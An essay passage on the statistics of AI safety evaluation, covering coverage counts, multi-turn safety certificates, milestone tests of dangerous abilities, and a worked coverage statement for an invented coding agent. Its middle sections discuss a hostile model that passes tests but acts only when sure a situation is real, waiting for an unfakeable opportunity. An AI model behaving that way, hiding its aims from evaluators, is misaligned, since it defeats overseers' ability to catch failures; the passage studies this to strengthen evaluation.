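Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) encountered this problem in *Blind-Spot Mass*, using data from wearable motion sensors. They counted a state as poorly covered if it had fewer than five examples. The poorly covered share grew when they divided 14 activities into 78 combinations of activity, sensor tilt and intensity, and it reached about 95% with a still finer division. They read this as a warning that most real conditions lack support in the data, but it is at least as much a result of dividing roughly 1,500 recordings among so many states.

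Evaluators will often learn more by counting types of failure than types of context. If 10,000 random conversations contain 40 failures, and five of those are each the only example of their kind, the chance that the next conversation shows a new kind of failure is about 0.05%. That probability might be spread over one unseen kind or a thousand, and the estimate doesn't measure their severity.

### Certificates for conversations and long tasks

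Some researchers offer certificates, which are upper limits on failure with a proof attached. The proof is only as useful as its assumptions. In *Lumos* (2025), the evaluator writes a program that draws connected items from a graph and turns them into the successive questions of a conversation. The system runs many of these conversations and computes a Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact version of the limits above that also works when there are failures. The certificate covers conversations the program would generate, and it extends to users' conversations only if somebody shows that the two are alike.

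Evaluators can also try to certify safety for any user, including a hostile one, by finding a lower bound on the probability that each turn is safe and multiplying these bounds. If each turn is safe with probability at least 95% from any safe state the conversation might have reached, the lower bound is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, for ten turns and about 8% for fifty. A 90% guarantee would limit the conversation to two turns.

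Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, improve on this by grouping similar conversation states into clusters. Staying within a cluster is usually safer than moving between clusters, so the bound uses the lower probability of safety only for turns that move between clusters. In their example of 20 turns with three such moves, the guarantee rises from 12% to 24%, which is still weak. They also prove that without some such structural assumption, simple multiplication gives the best possible guarantee.

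Liu and colleagues' formal guarantee covers an attacker who makes small edits to known messages, such as changing up to five characters. Real attackers change what they are asking for. When the researchers tried attacks that escalate over several turns, models stayed safe more often than the bound required, but that is an ordinary test result, and the guarantee doesn't cover those attacks. The researchers also estimated some of the bound's inputs by sampling, so an unsampled state could invalidate it.

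Evaluators often test for dangerous abilities by splitting a long task into milestones and starting the agent at each one in turn. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, ask what it shows if every attempt fails. The answer depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure, which evaluators rarely report. If a failure sends the agent back to the start, it must complete all k milestones in an unbroken run. With a success rate of p at each milestone and B attempts in total, its chance of finishing is roughly Bpᵏ when p is small. If the agent keeps its progress, the chance is roughly (Bp)ᵏ/k!. For four milestones, p = 0.1% and 100 attempts, the chance is 1 in 10 billion if the agent restarts after each failure and about 4 in a million if it keeps its progress.

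The same test record therefore supports different claims depending on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. With ten failed attempts at each of four milestones, if failures erase all progress, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues can certify at 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, they can certify the same bound for only 10 attempts. A coding agent that saves its files as it goes is closer to the second case.

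Both figures assume that the agent's chance of passing a milestone is no higher in real use than in the test, whatever happened earlier. This "transport assumption" is untested and can easily fail. Suppose two milestones depend on the same hidden fact, such as whether an administrator left a password lying around. If the password is there in 1% of cases, and the agent passes both milestones when it is and neither when it isn't, then the agent passes both 1% of the time, not the 0.01% that multiplying would suggest.

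### When the model can tell a safe test from a real opportunity

Every limit so far assumes that tests resemble real use in the ways that affect the model's behavior. Srivastava calculates how wrong an estimate can be when they don't. Suppose a feature is present in 1 in 100,000 test contexts but in 20% of real ones. One model never fails, and another fails whenever the feature is present and at no other time. After 10,000 random tests, there is a 90% chance that the feature has never come up. In that case the two models' test results look the same, although their real failure rates are 0% and 20%. Any method of estimating the real failure rate from these tests will be off by an average of at least 4.5 percentage points for at least one of the models.

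The feature can be innocent. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow and whose owner lives where it snows all the time. An evaluator who knows about the snow can add it to the tests. The problem is much harder to fix if the feature is that the situation is real rather than a test.

To test an untrusted model safely, evaluators limit the damage it can do, but a useful deployment has to give the model some real power. Alignment researchers call this difference the safe-to-dangerous shift. It matters most for the kind of model described earlier, which misbehaves only when it is confident that the opportunity is genuine. Such a model would only need to recognise a few real opportunities, not classify every situation correctly. A trustworthy model and a patient, hostile one would then both produce a clean record, and no number of further clean tests would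 help evaluators tell them apart.

Tests alone can't show that no serious failure exists, because a model that can distinguish tests from deployment might behave differently in each. Measuring whether the model can make this distinction doesn't easily solve the problem. Evaluators could build a fake test and a fake deployment and compare the model's behavior in each, but both have to be safe, so a clever model could correctly treat both as tests.

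*Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* proposes that trusted experts, with AI help, work in a copy of the test environment and in one with real access to tools, computers and the internet, and try to tell which is which. Unlike an untrusted model, they can safely explore the environment with real access. If they can't tell the two apart, a model of roughly human ability probably can't either. Because models are unusually good at inferring where a text came from, the proposal also trains a classifier, built on the model itself, on transcripts of the experts' work.

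The proposal is expensive, and its authors don't expect it to work for models well beyond human level. They also point out that the classifier only uses what the human experts chose to look at, while a model might use its skill at reading text to decide where to look for clues. A commenter objects that a model needs only one good opportunity, so out of a billion deployments it could wait for the one that no tester could have faked. If such a situation comes up once in 10 million deployments, the model gets about a hundred chances, while 10,000 tests have a 0.1% chance of including anything similar.

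Two other replies to the argument work against a model that takes some risks, but do little against one that acts only when it is certain. The first is that a hostile model also has to avoid mistakes. If it mistakes 1 test in 1,000 for a real opportunity and acts on it, 3,000 independent tests have a 95% chance of catching it. The second is that evaluators don't have to cover every kind of opportunity, provided the model can't work out which kinds they covered. If they pick the kinds at random and keep the choice secret, the model can't safely assume that an unusual situation is real.

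Developers can also make the shift smaller by releasing a model with the same restricted permissions it had in the tests, then widening them gradually under monitoring, though each new permission is still untested. The argument also applies only to models that conceal their aims. Making up citations doesn't depend on concealment, so it should appear in tests as well as in real use, and a test record without made-up citations is about as strong evidence as the statistics suggest.

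### An example of a coverage statement

No number of tests can justify the claim "the model is safe", so evaluators should publish what the tests covered alongside the results. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) recommends this for self-driving cars. Evaluators would keep every result but state which conditions have too little evidence behind them. In a trial with 1,000 images for testing a pedestrian detector, only two were night scenes. Even perfect results on both would not rule out a failure rate as high as 78% at night, and an overall score would not show this.

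Vishwarupe and colleagues add that a claim should match the level of the evidence. A test of single replies supports claims about single replies, but it provides little evidence about whole conversations or a product with its own tools and human oversight.

Here is a statement for an invented coding agent:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Population | Sessions by individual subscribers who let the company use their data |
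| Exclusions | Business accounts, and sessions whose files the company could not restore |
| Dates | Sessions from September 2026, tests from 12 to 16 October 2026 |
| Set-up | Release candidate with the September system prompt and simulated tools; whole tasks of up to 200 steps |
| Strata and weights | Short edits (90%), long sessions without live database access (9.9%), long sessions with it (0.1%) |
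| Counts | 1,500, 900 and 600 different sessions, drawn at random within each stratum and run once each |
| Failure | The agent changes something the user told it to leave alone |
| Results | 0, 1 and 27 failures |
| Upper limits at 95% confidence | 0.2%, 0.5% and 6% |
| Detection limit for other failures | 95% chance of at least one appearance if the rate is 0.2%, 0.33% or 0.5% in the respective strata |
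| Grading | The grader found 46 of 50 planted failures; the limits above assume it misses none |
| Worst-case search | 500 audits of sessions with live database access found two further kinds of failure, with no estimate of their frequency |
| Untested contexts | Tasks over 200 steps, several agents working together, languages other than English, users trying to cause harm, and any situation the model would recognise as real |

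The deployment-weighted estimate is about 0.016%, but if every stratum were at its upper limit, the overall rate would be about 0.24%. Short edits account for three-quarters of that 0.24%, even though the tests found no failures in them, because 1,500 runs are not many for a stratum that makes up 90% of use. A company that wants a tighter overall limit should therefore test more short edits, although nearly all the known failures are in the database sessions.

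The statement also goes out of date. If the company gives the agent access to email in November, none of these numbers will apply to sessions that use email.
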